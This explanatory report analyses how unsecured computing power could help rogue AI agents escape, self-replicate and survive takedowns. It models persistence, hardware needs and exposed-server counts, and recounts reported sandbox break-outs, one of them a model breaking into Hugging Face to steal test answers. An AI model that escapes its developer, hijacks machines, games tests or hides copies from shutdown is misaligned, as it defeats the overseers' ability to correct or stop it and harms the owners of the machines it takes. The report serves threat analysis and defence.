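# Unsecured computing power and the risk of rogue AI agents

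## What unsecured compute is and what an AI agent could use it for

Unsecured compute is computing power that someone other than its owner can use. For example, a server may answer requests from anyone on the internet, the key to a cloud account may have leaked, or a rack of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run) may sit in a data centre where nobody monitors it. Criminals have used badly protected computers for decades, first to send spam and later to mine cryptocurrency. Internet scans show that a great many unsecured machines now run AI models.

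AI safety researchers worry about a different user, a rogue AI agent. An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a computer over many steps, issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next command. An agent is rogue if it acts outside the control of its developer and operator, towards ends they did not authorise. Loss of control is the wider situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Any agent that escaped its developer would need somewhere to run. How much would the world's poorly protected computing power help it gather resources and persist, and would securing that computing power make much difference?

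An agent with money, earned or stolen, might rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company, so unsecured compute matters for its advantages over renting: it is free, it usually requires no identity check, and its owner may be slow to notice the agent. How much these advantages matter depends on what the machine can do for an agent. Public discussion is often muddled on this point because an agent is several programs running on several computers.

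### The parts of an agent

A trained language model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the trained model to get output, which is called inference. On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. It sends the model a description of the situation, carries out any command in the reply, adds the result to the record and repeats. The harness needs no GPU and can run on an old laptop.

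Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a blog post from an AI safety nonprofit, describes how these parts are usually arranged. An inference server holds the weights and produces text. A scaffold server runs the loop. An execution server runs the code that the model writes, ideally inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from everything the agent shouldn't touch. The post argues that these will almost certainly be different computers even at a careless company, partly because it is cheaper for many agents to share one inference service. It therefore argues against the phrase "the machine that the AI agent is running on". When an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude works on someone's laptop, the laptop executes the code while the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre, and the agent has no better way to reach them from the laptop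 than an outside hacker would.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service that separates the parts in the same way and adds a log of everything that has happened in the session, stored apart from the harness. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's engineers did this for reliability, but it also means that an agent can carry on as long as it has the log, a copy of some ordinary software, and access to a model.

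### Four kinds of resource

An exposed endpoint is a server that accepts requests from the internet without checking who sends them. If it runs a language model, an agent can query that model but cannot normally install its own weights there. The agent could use the endpoint to draft text or code for free, or its harness could send every step there, so that the agent runs on the owner's model. A leaked key to a paid AI service gives much the same access, often to a far stronger model, until someone revokes the key. Criminals already use other people's AI services and model servers without permission and at the owners' expense, which security firms call LLMjacking.

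A GPU machine on which an agent can install and start software can hold the agent's own weights if the machine has enough memory and the agent has the weights file. An agent needs such a machine to self-replicate, which means setting up a working copy of itself, including both model and harness, on another machine.

Accounts that can rent machines are another source of compute. A stolen cloud login lets an intruder rent one GPU machine, or fifty, within minutes. The limits are commercial: spending caps, fraud checks, GPU shortages, and an owner who will eventually look at the bill.

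Ordinary computers without a suitable GPU are by far the most common kind of unsecured compute. An agent can run its harness on one, keep its log there, and attack other systems from it. It could also store a copy of the weights on the disk, which takes no special hardware. But it would still need a model running elsewhere for inference at any useful speed.

Only some of these resources can be turned into others. A rental account can be used to get a GPU machine, which can do anything an ordinary computer can. An exposed endpoint doesn't give an agent control of the underlying machine unless there is a further weakness to exploit. A count of "exposed AI servers" is therefore a poor measure of how many places a rogue agent could run, and most of the machines counted may be useless for running a large model.

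### What a shutdown can reach

An AI agent can act from almost anywhere even if its model's weights have never left the developer. Its harness can run on an outside computer with a valid key, send requests to the developer's inference server, and carry out on that outside computer the commands in the text it receives. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described this possibility as "the weights didn't leave, but the harness did". The post was a response to the July 2026 incident, recounted in Policy Gradients' *Control Failure*, in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and hosted its "self-migrating command-and-control" on public cloud services.

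An agent like this has a single point of failure, which the developer controls. If the developer revokes the key or takes the model offline, every copy of the harness stops at its next request. The difficulty is identifying the agent's requests. As the same commenter observed, an agent could pay for inference with stolen money once its model was on public sale, and its requests would then be mixed in with those of millions of paying customers. Withdrawing the model from everyone would still stop the agent, but a company would hesitate a long time before doing that.

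An AI agent running from copied weights on other hardware doesn't depend on its developer's servers. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike's rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. Once the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer can only write to the people who administer them, who may not answer. Leike also thinks that a leak of weights is probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find.

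With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, that situation exists from the day of release. The developer cannot shut the model down, and an agent built on it would not need to steal anything except computing power. Unsecured GPU machines are most directly relevant to this case. In an intermediate case, an agent running on a closed model could set up a successor on an open-weight model and give it its log and instructions. The successor would keep running after the original model was shut down. However, it would be a different model, usually a weaker one, and it is uncertain whether it would pursue the same goals, since a model's dispositions lie largely in its weights.

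A set of agents running without human knowledge or permission is usually called a rogue deployment. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides these into external ones, where the weights have been copied out, and internal ones, where the agents run unnoticed on the developer's own systems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, treats the two as separate pathways to harm. In the external pathway, the model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up a harness there, and then pays for or steals more compute. Anthropic rated the stakes of this pathway as limited. It judged that even a successful copy would be less likely to cause major or irreversible harm than most of the other pathways it considered, such as a model inside the company sabotaging safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. It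 also thought that catching a model trying to copy itself might reduce risk by more than a successful copy would increase it. Anthropic made this assessment in April 2026, and it covered only one model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in general from very low to low.

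For the internal pathway, Anthropic lists a safeguard that it calls weak, which is that chips suitable for inference are so valuable that many employees would be in a position to notice and investigate unwanted use. This does not apply to an unmonitored GPU in someone else's data centre, although an agent running there would lose its access to the developer's systems.

### Breaking out, breaking in and full escape

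News stories about AI systems "escaping" group together events that differ greatly in seriousness. An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of its sandbox, for instance by reaching the internet from a computer that should not have had general internet access. It breaks in when it gains access to someone else's machine or service. A full escape requires the model's weights to end up on hardware outside the developer's control and to run there with a harness.

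Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to get out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. According to a footnote, the sandbox was separate from the system that held the weights, and the model did not show that it could reach them, "which would be necessary to operate fully independently of Anthropic". The test therefore showed only a break-out, and it does not settle whether the model could have reached its weights, because the model was told only to get out and send a message.

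The Hugging Face case involved both of the lesser events. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the model broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and then broke in to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test it was taking. The word "escape" confused enough people that *AI escaped its sandbox*, another LessWrong post, set out to explain it to readers who had never used an agent. *But have the weights left the server* argued that after every such incident, the developer should have to demonstrate that no copy of the model is running somewhere else. Several commenters replied that the weights almost certainly sat on separate and better guarded machines, and one cited Redwood Research's account of the architecture. They are probably right about the machines, but an argument from the usual architecture only gives a reason to expect that no copy is running elsewhere, and the post had asked for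 evidence.

### How much machine a model needs

Whether a given computer could host a full escape is largely a matter of memory. The weights have to fit, and the size of the weights is easy to work out:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Users then often round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This makes the model somewhat less accurate but much smaller. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits and needs a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At 4 bits it takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a good gaming card.

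A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a standard server with eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB in total). At 16 bits, it would need four such servers. The largest open-weight models no longer fit on one of these servers, even at 4 bits. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1,400 GB, which requires eighteen 80 GB GPUs. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, with 288 GB each, would be more than enough to hold them.

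The weights are only part of the bill. While a model works it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text before it, so as not to recompute them each time. In a standard design, the memory for this is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

where the heads are the units through which each layer looks back at earlier text, and the 2 is there because each stores two sets of numbers. Take a mid-sized model with 64 layers, 8 such heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number. Each token then costs about 0.26 MB. That sounds trivial, but agents accumulate long records of commands and outputs, and 100,000 tokens would take 26 GB, nearly twice the space of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A gaming card with 32 GB would run out at roughly 70,000 tokens.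 Many recent designs cut this cost, some of them steeply, so the figure is an illustration of scale and not a constant.

Speed is another limit. To produce one token, the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, so its maximum speed in tokens per second is the memory's bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, reads about 1,800 GB a second, which for 13.5 GB of weights allows at most about 130 tokens a second. The main memory of an ordinary desktop reads perhaps 90 GB a second, which allows about 7 tokens. An ordinary computer can therefore run a small model slowly, so machines that hold weights and machines that run only the harness are less distinct than the four categories suggest. At these speeds, a task that needs a million tokens of output would take the gaming card a little over two hours and the desktop about forty, plus the time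 to read the input, which is also slow on ordinary processors. Many of the largest models run faster than their size would suggest because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion at a time reads 16 GB per token at 4 bits, about as much as a small model, but it still has to keep all 500 GB in memory.

An agent could pool many weak machines to run one strong model, but the model would run very slowly. Inside a server, the GPUs exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second with delays of millionths of a second, so it is practical to split each layer of the model across all of them and combine the partial results, typically twice per layer. A model with 64 layers would then need 128 exchanges per token. Over the internet, at 50 milliseconds an exchange, a single token would take more than six seconds and a reply of 500 tokens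 would take nearly an hour.

The alternative is to give each machine a run of consecutive layers and pass the work down the chain, which needs only one small transfer between neighbours. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would need at least sixteen gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each. With 50 milliseconds per hop, each token spends 0.8 seconds in transit alone, and the next token cannot start until it is finished. Generating a million tokens in sequence would therefore take over nine days. The chain can serve several conversations at once, which raises total output but doesn't speed up any one of them. It also halts whenever a machine drops out, as hijacked machines do when their owners restart them. Sixteen scattered gaming cards are much better at running sixteen copies of a small model than one copy of a large one, so their usefulness to an agent depends on how good the small model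 is.

### How fast small models are catching up

By most measures, small models are improving very quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number the model actually has. The best density among open models released since 2023, measured on five common benchmarks, doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly twelvefold increase each year. Taken at face value, this trend means that in about seventeen months a 27-billion-parameter model running on a gaming card could do what now takes a trillion parameters and an eight-GPU server.

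*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found a similar rate in another data set. Across more than 5,000 models, the size needed for an average score of 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. The results come from a leaderboard where the highest score was only 52%, and the Llama models in the comparison stop at version 3.3, from December 2024, so they describe the early part of the trend better than the present. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten V100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would meet the upper estimate for every campaign. The calculation assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven.

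*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that a single RTX 5090, a home graphics card costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The gap is narrower when models aren't limited to one card. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average on Epoch AI's combined index, a gap similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

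These lags are probably somewhat too short here. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* tested for a similar effect by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight that have private questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. An agent trying to keep itself running on unfamiliar machines would face problems nobody had tuned it for, so the private figure seems the better guide.

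A small model from 2026 reasons far better than one from 2023 but stores no more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on how many facts they could recall. If factual knowledge followed the same law as reasoning, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured trend was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Limited factual knowledge may be a modest handicap for an agent with internet access, which can look things up, though each lookup takes time and leaves traces, and the model needs some idea of what to look for.

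So the number of machines that could host a capable agent is growing even without new GPUs, because single cards can now do work that once needed a server. But inference is also getting cheaper to buy. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better chips, and better algorithms. An agent with a little money and a way to spend it therefore has less need for unsecured servers, and avoiding identity checks may come to matter more to it than getting compute for free.

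## The part that available compute plays in threat models

Most published threat models assume that a rogue AI agent would pay for its computing power. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a loop they called self-proliferation. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), an AI system in this loop earns revenue, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and then uses the additional agents to earn more revenue.

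*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early paper from the evaluation organisation METR, turned a similar loop into a threshold for testing models. To count as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system must be able to make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, and install and improve its own weights and scaffolding on new machines. It doesn't have to be able to steal its weights from its developer, because METR wanted the threshold to remain useful even if somebody had leaked the weights and an agent might be able to download them.

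The words "or other resources" could include computing power that nobody pays for. But in two detailed scenarios published since then, one from METR in 2024 and one from academic researchers in 2026, the agents mostly buy or rent their computing power.

### METR's rogue replication scenario

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, in November 2024. The paper's figures describe the markets of that time. Its scenario starts when a model leaves its developer's control, for example because the developer releases the weights or someone steals them, and some of the agents running on it end up working for no one.

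These agents need an income. METR's example is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account. METR calculated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The agents would spend the money on GPUs. They are not legal entities, which could make buying harder, but METR thought that basic identity checks would probably not stop them. They could also buy gaming cards at retail, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power then used for inference. With more GPUs the agents could run more copies of themselves, and METR thought the population might reach thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is enough running AI to do the work of one person. The agents would spread over many small clusters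 to survive attempts at shutdown. After consulting experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these clusters hidden. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one GPU costs about $17,500 a year. An annual income of $200 million would rent roughly 11,400 GPUs, or 1,425 servers with eight GPUs each. If each server did the work of ten people, the agents would amount to about 14,000 human-equivalents. To reach a million, each server would have to do the work of 700 people. That is somewhat plausible, since one server handles many conversations at once and the price of a given level of performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year. After two years of such price falls, the same income would support between 350,000 and 1.4 million human-equivalents.

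The income is the weaker part of the estimate. METR's 5% share is hypothetical, and to capture it, rogue agents would have to compete with human criminals who have access to the same models and already know how to move stolen money. Victims would also adapt.

METR gave the scenario low priority in its own work. In an online debate earlier in 2024, Wijk had said only that roughly human-level rogue agents might be hard to shut down completely. He did not think the skills involved would by themselves let the agents take over or do significant damage, nor did he think most of the field's attention should go to the threat of fairly dumb agents copying themselves until they caused a massive disaster.

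Later assessments of other scenarios have reached similar conclusions. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that escapes and gathers resources with one that an institution has deployed legitimately and that drifts beyond its intended limits. It treated the second scenario as the nearer-term priority because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. Anthropic similarly judged that a successful escape would be less harmful than sabotage inside the company.

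### Where unsecured compute comes in

A newly loose agent in METR's scenario would have trouble getting started, because it has no money and cannot earn any without a machine to run on. If a human criminal launches it, the criminal can pay for the first machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, distinguishes deliberate launches from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and notes that the latter face additional barriers. Unsecured compute could make paying for the first machine less of a barrier. One neglected GPU server, or one leaked key to a paid AI service, would be enough for the agent to start earning money, and it could then rent machines. Because the agent needs unsecured compute only to get started, the total amount in the world matters only through how long the agent takes to find some.

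Unsecured compute could also be a refuge for rogue agents. If the agents ran mostly on rented servers, and the cloud companies found and closed all those accounts in one week, a few copies on unmonitored machines could start the population again. Even a dormant copy, with the weights and the log stored on an ordinary disk, might be enough if some program could later restart it on a GPU. A refuge needs very little capacity, but it has to be somewhere the people carrying out the takedown don't look.

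Finally, rogue agents could get most of their computing power from stolen machines. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 forum post by a writer called Derelict, bases its argument on an experiment in which agents copied themselves from machine to machine on a closed network and ran on whatever computing power they found. Such agents never need to earn money to pay for computing power. Derelict concedes that they use so much of it that owners ought to notice, but fears that more careful agents would be less conspicuous. One commenter expected the agents to hit the worst-secured networks first and to do perhaps not much more damage than conventional attacks.

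How much free compute is worth to an agent depends on how hard it is to make a living. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse an AI system that pays for its own operation and carries on without any human sponsor. Its break-even condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue over some period and $C$ is everything the agent spends in that period on inference, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

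Few agents seem to have come near earning enough to pay for their own compute. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous operation. An agent with that income and that model would barely cover its inference. Renting an eight-GPU server at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $2,688 a week, about 13 times what the blogging agent earned. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best agents of 2025 completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That figure shows how recently the economics looked hopeless, but it is less useful as a guide to the present because today's agents are much stronger.

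An agent that hijacks machines pays almost nothing for inference or rented computers. It loses more to failed attempts, because it has to search for machines and loses its work whenever an owner reclaims one. Hijacking also gets around an objection that another participant raised in the 2024 debate, that companies running AI agents for profit will compete until the price of an agent's work is close to the cost of its computing power, which leaves no margin for a rogue agent that pays the same bills. An agent that pays nothing for compute could undercut all of these companies and support itself on work that loses money for everyone else.

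### When copies outlast takedowns

An agent that can pay its way is still easy to stop if it runs in one place. Qu and colleagues therefore add a condition for persistence:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

For a rogue agent to persist by copying itself, new working copies must appear faster than people remove old ones. The lineage then survives the loss of any single copy. Qu and colleagues have in mind copies that buy their own cloud servers, but the condition applies equally to copies running on hijacked servers.

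An example with invented rates shows how the speed of removal can determine whether a population of rogue copies grows or dies out. Suppose that each copy sets up a new one every ten days on average, a rate of 0.10 a day, and lasts an average of twenty days before it is removed, a rate of 0.05. The population then grows by about 5% a day and doubles every two weeks, so ten copies become a thousand in about three months. If owners and cloud companies remove copies three times as fast, the average copy lasts under a week. The same population then halves every two weeks and has probably vanished within a few months.

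The averages don't show how much luck matters at the start. With a copying rate of 0.10 and a removal rate of 0.05, a single copy has an even chance of leaving no surviving descendants, because the computer's owner may well find it before it has reproduced. With ten independent copies, the chance that every line dies out is about one in a thousand. Responding promptly to the first few copies therefore does far more good than the same effort later.

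Growth also stops when the machines run out. Let $K$ be the number of machines that the agents could use, and suppose that an attempt to set up a new copy fails if it lands on a machine that already has one. The population then settles at

$$N^* = K\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)$$

With 1,000 usable machines and the rates above, it settles at 500. Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that people can catch again after recovering.

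That calculation assumes that owners clean a machine but leave it as vulnerable as before. If they secure it permanently, the supply of vulnerable machines shrinks as the agents spread. Of 1,000 vulnerable machines, the agents would occupy about 800 at some point before the last copy disappeared. The population could last only if new unsecured machines kept appearing. With five new ones a day and an average stay of twenty days, the population would level off at about 100 copies. The number of unsecured machines already online therefore affects only the first wave, while the long-run population depends on how fast people add new ones.

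The persistence condition applies least well to coordinated takedowns because it treats removals as separate events. A cloud company can close thousands of accounts in an afternoon, and a developer can stop every harness that relies on a key by revoking it. If one such operation removes 99% of the 500 copies, the remaining five have about a 3% probability of dying out by chance. If they survive, the population returns to half its former size in about three months. An operation that reached all 500 would eliminate the population, so even five neglected machines where copies could survive would be very valuable to the agents.

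### Shutting rogue agents out of most GPUs

The 2024 debate that Wijk joined began with a post arguing that AI safety researchers were neglecting autonomous replication. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, defended the post's argument. He argued that once someone released or leaked a model that could pay for its own operation and adapt to countermeasures, it would probably be too late to stop it, because the agent could spread again if it survived in even one place. He estimated a 60% chance that full adaptation would trigger a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

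Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought the opposite. He expected rogue agents to live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would attract the police. Ngo compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme during an arms race between the United States and China. The programme would be a real problem, but it would fall further behind each year, and the great powers could deal with it if they ever resolved their arms race. He made an exception for superintelligent agents, which he thought could overcome all these obstacles.

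Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, agreed that the scenario was not very compelling by itself, but he worried that it would undermine the response to other dangers. If governments and companies seriously tried to slow AI development, powerful rogue agents might make the attempt 20% less likely to work, since those agents would not slow down with everyone else. Ngo replied that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also throttle the agents.

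Ngo and Greenblatt also disagreed about buying compute. Ngo expected it to be hard to stop the crimes but relatively easy to stop the proceeds being spent on compute. Greenblatt doubted this, because authorities would have to control who bought or rented ordinary eight-GPU servers. Another participant had rented three the week before without any identity check. Even the largest models might run on such servers. Wijk estimated, hastily by his own account, that a model of about 10 terabytes could run across twenty of them joined by an ordinary data-centre connection, with the GPUs 20 to 25% busy. That would be wasteful, but it would work for an agent that cared more about total output than quick replies.

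Wijk's claim was narrower than Segerie's. He thought that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as companies handled newer chips more carefully. He explicitly declined to claim that they could get even 5% of all GPUs. He argued only that a concerted effort might still fail to remove every rogue agent. He and Ngo could both be right, because Ngo was mostly arguing about the largest share of GPUs that rogue agents could hold, and Wijk about the smallest number of agents that people could reduce them to. They disagreed about whether a small population that nobody can eradicate does much harm.

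More recent work supports both halves. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips when weighted by performance, which supports Ngo's point about share. But the absolute number of chips elsewhere is growing, and by Barnett's figures a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A rogue population could therefore have far too few chips to train a competitive successor and still have plenty to run on.

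Barnett thinks that a dangerous model that could replicate by itself might be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. He cites a RAND study that considered measures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and switching off the global internet, and he doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres have shielding. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes a spreading population as having "no single off switch". Barnett adds the qualification, which Ngo would probably accept, that some self-replicating systems might spread widely and still be far from able to do large-scale harm.

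Bollinger and colleagues argue that rogue agents may be easier to find than this suggests, because a frontier-capable agent has to send every step of its reasoning through one of a small number of cloud providers. Traffic to those providers is therefore the most reliable place to look for it. The argument is good for agents that run on closed models, but it fails for an open-weight model on a hijacked GPU server, which never needs to contact a provider. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can observe less as agents move from the cloud onto local machines. They rate the feasibility of detecting replication as low from public information, but high if regulators can get private data.

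So the share that rogue agents could hold seems likely to stay small, though the argument is weaker for machines than for money. A company that has paid for an eight-GPU server wants to use it and will usually notice if it slows down. Neglect is more common among cheap machines that run small models.

### If unsecured compute were ten times scarcer or more plentiful

Nobody knows how much computing power a rogue agent could use without permission, so the table shows which of these conclusions would still hold if the estimate were far off. It uses the invented rates from above and varies the number of usable machines under three assumptions.

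| Usable machines | Copies, if both rates stay fixed | Copies, if new copies appear in proportion to the machines available | Copies, if removal speeds up as the population grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 455 |

With fixed rates, ten times as many machines support ten times as many copies. The second set of results applies if agents spend most of their time searching for machines. A tenth as many machines then means a tenth as many new copies each day, so the persistence condition fails and the population dies out. The threshold in this example is 500 machines, so the supply would have to fall by at least half. The last set follows Ngo's remark that rogue agents become easier to detect as their number grows. It assumes that the daily removal rate rises by one percentage point for every hundred copies. Ten times as many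 machines then less than doubles the population, because its size is limited by how hard people are looking for the agents.

A shortage of unsecured machines would hurt agents that run entirely on hijacked ones, and might eliminate them, but it would do much less harm to agents that earn money. If unsecured servers became ten times harder to find, those agents would rent more computing power, as they already do in METR's scenario. Their earnings and providers' checks would then limit how much they could rent.

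Changing the supply of unsecured compute does not easily overturn the conclusion that rogue agents could not compete with the leading companies. If a rogue population starts to look like a serious rival at Wijk's figure of 5% of all GPUs, a tenfold increase in unsecured compute would carry the agents past that point only if they could already seize at least 0.5% of the world's GPUs. If they could seize only 0.05%, the same increase would give them 0.5%, scattered over many owners' machines and badly suited to training large models.

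Starting capital is different again, because the agent has to find a machine before its developer stops it. Suppose that a newly loose agent takes two hours on average to find a usable machine, and that its developer takes a day on average to notice and stop it. The agent succeeds 92% of the time. Ten times as many available machines would raise its chances only to 99%, while a tenth as many would lengthen the average search to twenty hours and lower its chances to 55%. If the developer also stopped it within two hours on average, its chances would fall to 9%. Faster detection alone, with the original number of machines, would cut them from 92% to 50%.

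## Internet scans of exposed AI servers

The population examples above assumed 1,000 usable machines because nobody knows the real number. The closest thing to a count comes from internet scans, most of which looked for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. The published totals range from 1,139 servers to roughly 300,000, mostly because the scans used different methods. Allowing for those differences, about 20,000 to 25,000 Ollama servers seem to be reachable at any one time. Perhaps half of them are genuine, and far fewer would let a stranger run a capable model.

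### How a scan counts servers

A scanner sends a short connection request to every address on the internet and records which ones reply. IPv4, the older and still standard type of address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, so a scanner sending a million requests a second can try them all in about 72 minutes. But each address also has about 65,000 numbered channels, called ports, on which a program might be listening, and many scans cover only the popular ones. When a program replies, the scanner requests more information, such as a page title or version number, and compares it with known patterns to identify the program. Companies such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA store the results in searchable indexes.

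Many researchers start from an existing index instead of scanning the internet themselves. Cisco, the networking company, published a count based on this method in September 2025. Its researchers searched Shodan for Ollama servers and sent a few harmless test requests to each one. They found over 1,000 of their 1,139 servers in the first ten minutes. However, they could find only servers that Shodan had already catalogued and labelled correctly, on the ports that hosting programs normally use. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), which drew on scans of every port, found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on unusual ports.

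Internet scans can't detect machines behind firewalls that block incoming connections. They also miss programs that don't identify themselves, and they can't cover every IPv6 address because there are far too many. A scan shows only that a program replied from some address, so researchers have to infer the processor and the owner from whatever the program reveals.

Ollama servers end up on these lists because of a single setting. A fresh installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner who wants to use it from another machine can change that setting to open it to the whole network, but Ollama has no password feature. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, users have been asking for one since 2023, but the maintainers have turned down working code for it and recommend putting a separate program in front of the server. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini,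 2026) describes this as a common pattern in AI software, where developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one.

### Why the totals differ so much

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that repeating Cisco's search in April 2026 returned over 25,000 servers. The post acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this alone cannot explain a 22-fold increase in seven months.

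Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, took 155,423 Ollama listings from FOFA's index in April 2025 and got some kind of reply from 22,831. In September 2025, Censys found 21,100 hosts in a single day, while Cisco reported 1,139 that same month. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, September 2026) found nearly 20,000 on Shodan. These four figures span well over a year and show no clear growth.

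Most of the largest totals add up addresses seen over many months. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys and recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days. Elzer and colleagues cite a similar study by Xu and colleagues, which observed 152,137 over 362 days. A server that keeps its address counts once, whether someone rented it in the cloud for an afternoon or ran it all year. But home internet providers often give customers new addresses, and a machine counts again each time its address changes. If 5,000 home servers changed address every ten days, they would add nearly 150,000 hosts to a 293-day total.

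The security company Cyera gave the highest figure, roughly 300,000, in May 2026. That is about twelve times what Shodan had listed a month earlier, so it is probably not the number of separate machines online at one moment.

Many of the servers are also decoys, known as honeypots, that security researchers set up to imitate badly protected servers and record who connects. Over half of the hosts in Censys's one-day count were in a single Amazon network, and Censys concluded that many of them were decoys. Removing the suspicious hosts halved the total to 10,600. LeakIX's February 2026 figure of 12,269 servers that required no authentication is close to that.

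A listing in an index does not always correspond to a machine. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 listings for various AI programs under one obscure web domain, all served from two addresses.

| Count of Ollama servers | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | September 2025 | Cisco: servers that one index had catalogued and labelled |
| 10,600 | September 2025 | Censys: one day, without likely decoys |
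| 12,269 | February 2026 | LeakIX: servers requiring no authentication |
| Nearly 20,000 | 2026 | Elzer and colleagues: one search of an index |
| 21,100 | September 2025 | Censys: one day, with likely decoys |
| Over 25,000 | April 2026 | *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*: Cisco's search repeated |
| 152,137 | 362 days | Xu and colleagues: running total |
| 155,423 | April 2025 | Hou and colleagues: index listings, most of which did not reply |
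| 175,108 | 293 days | SentinelLABS and Censys: running total |
| Roughly 300,000 | May 2026 | Cyera |

### Which servers stay online

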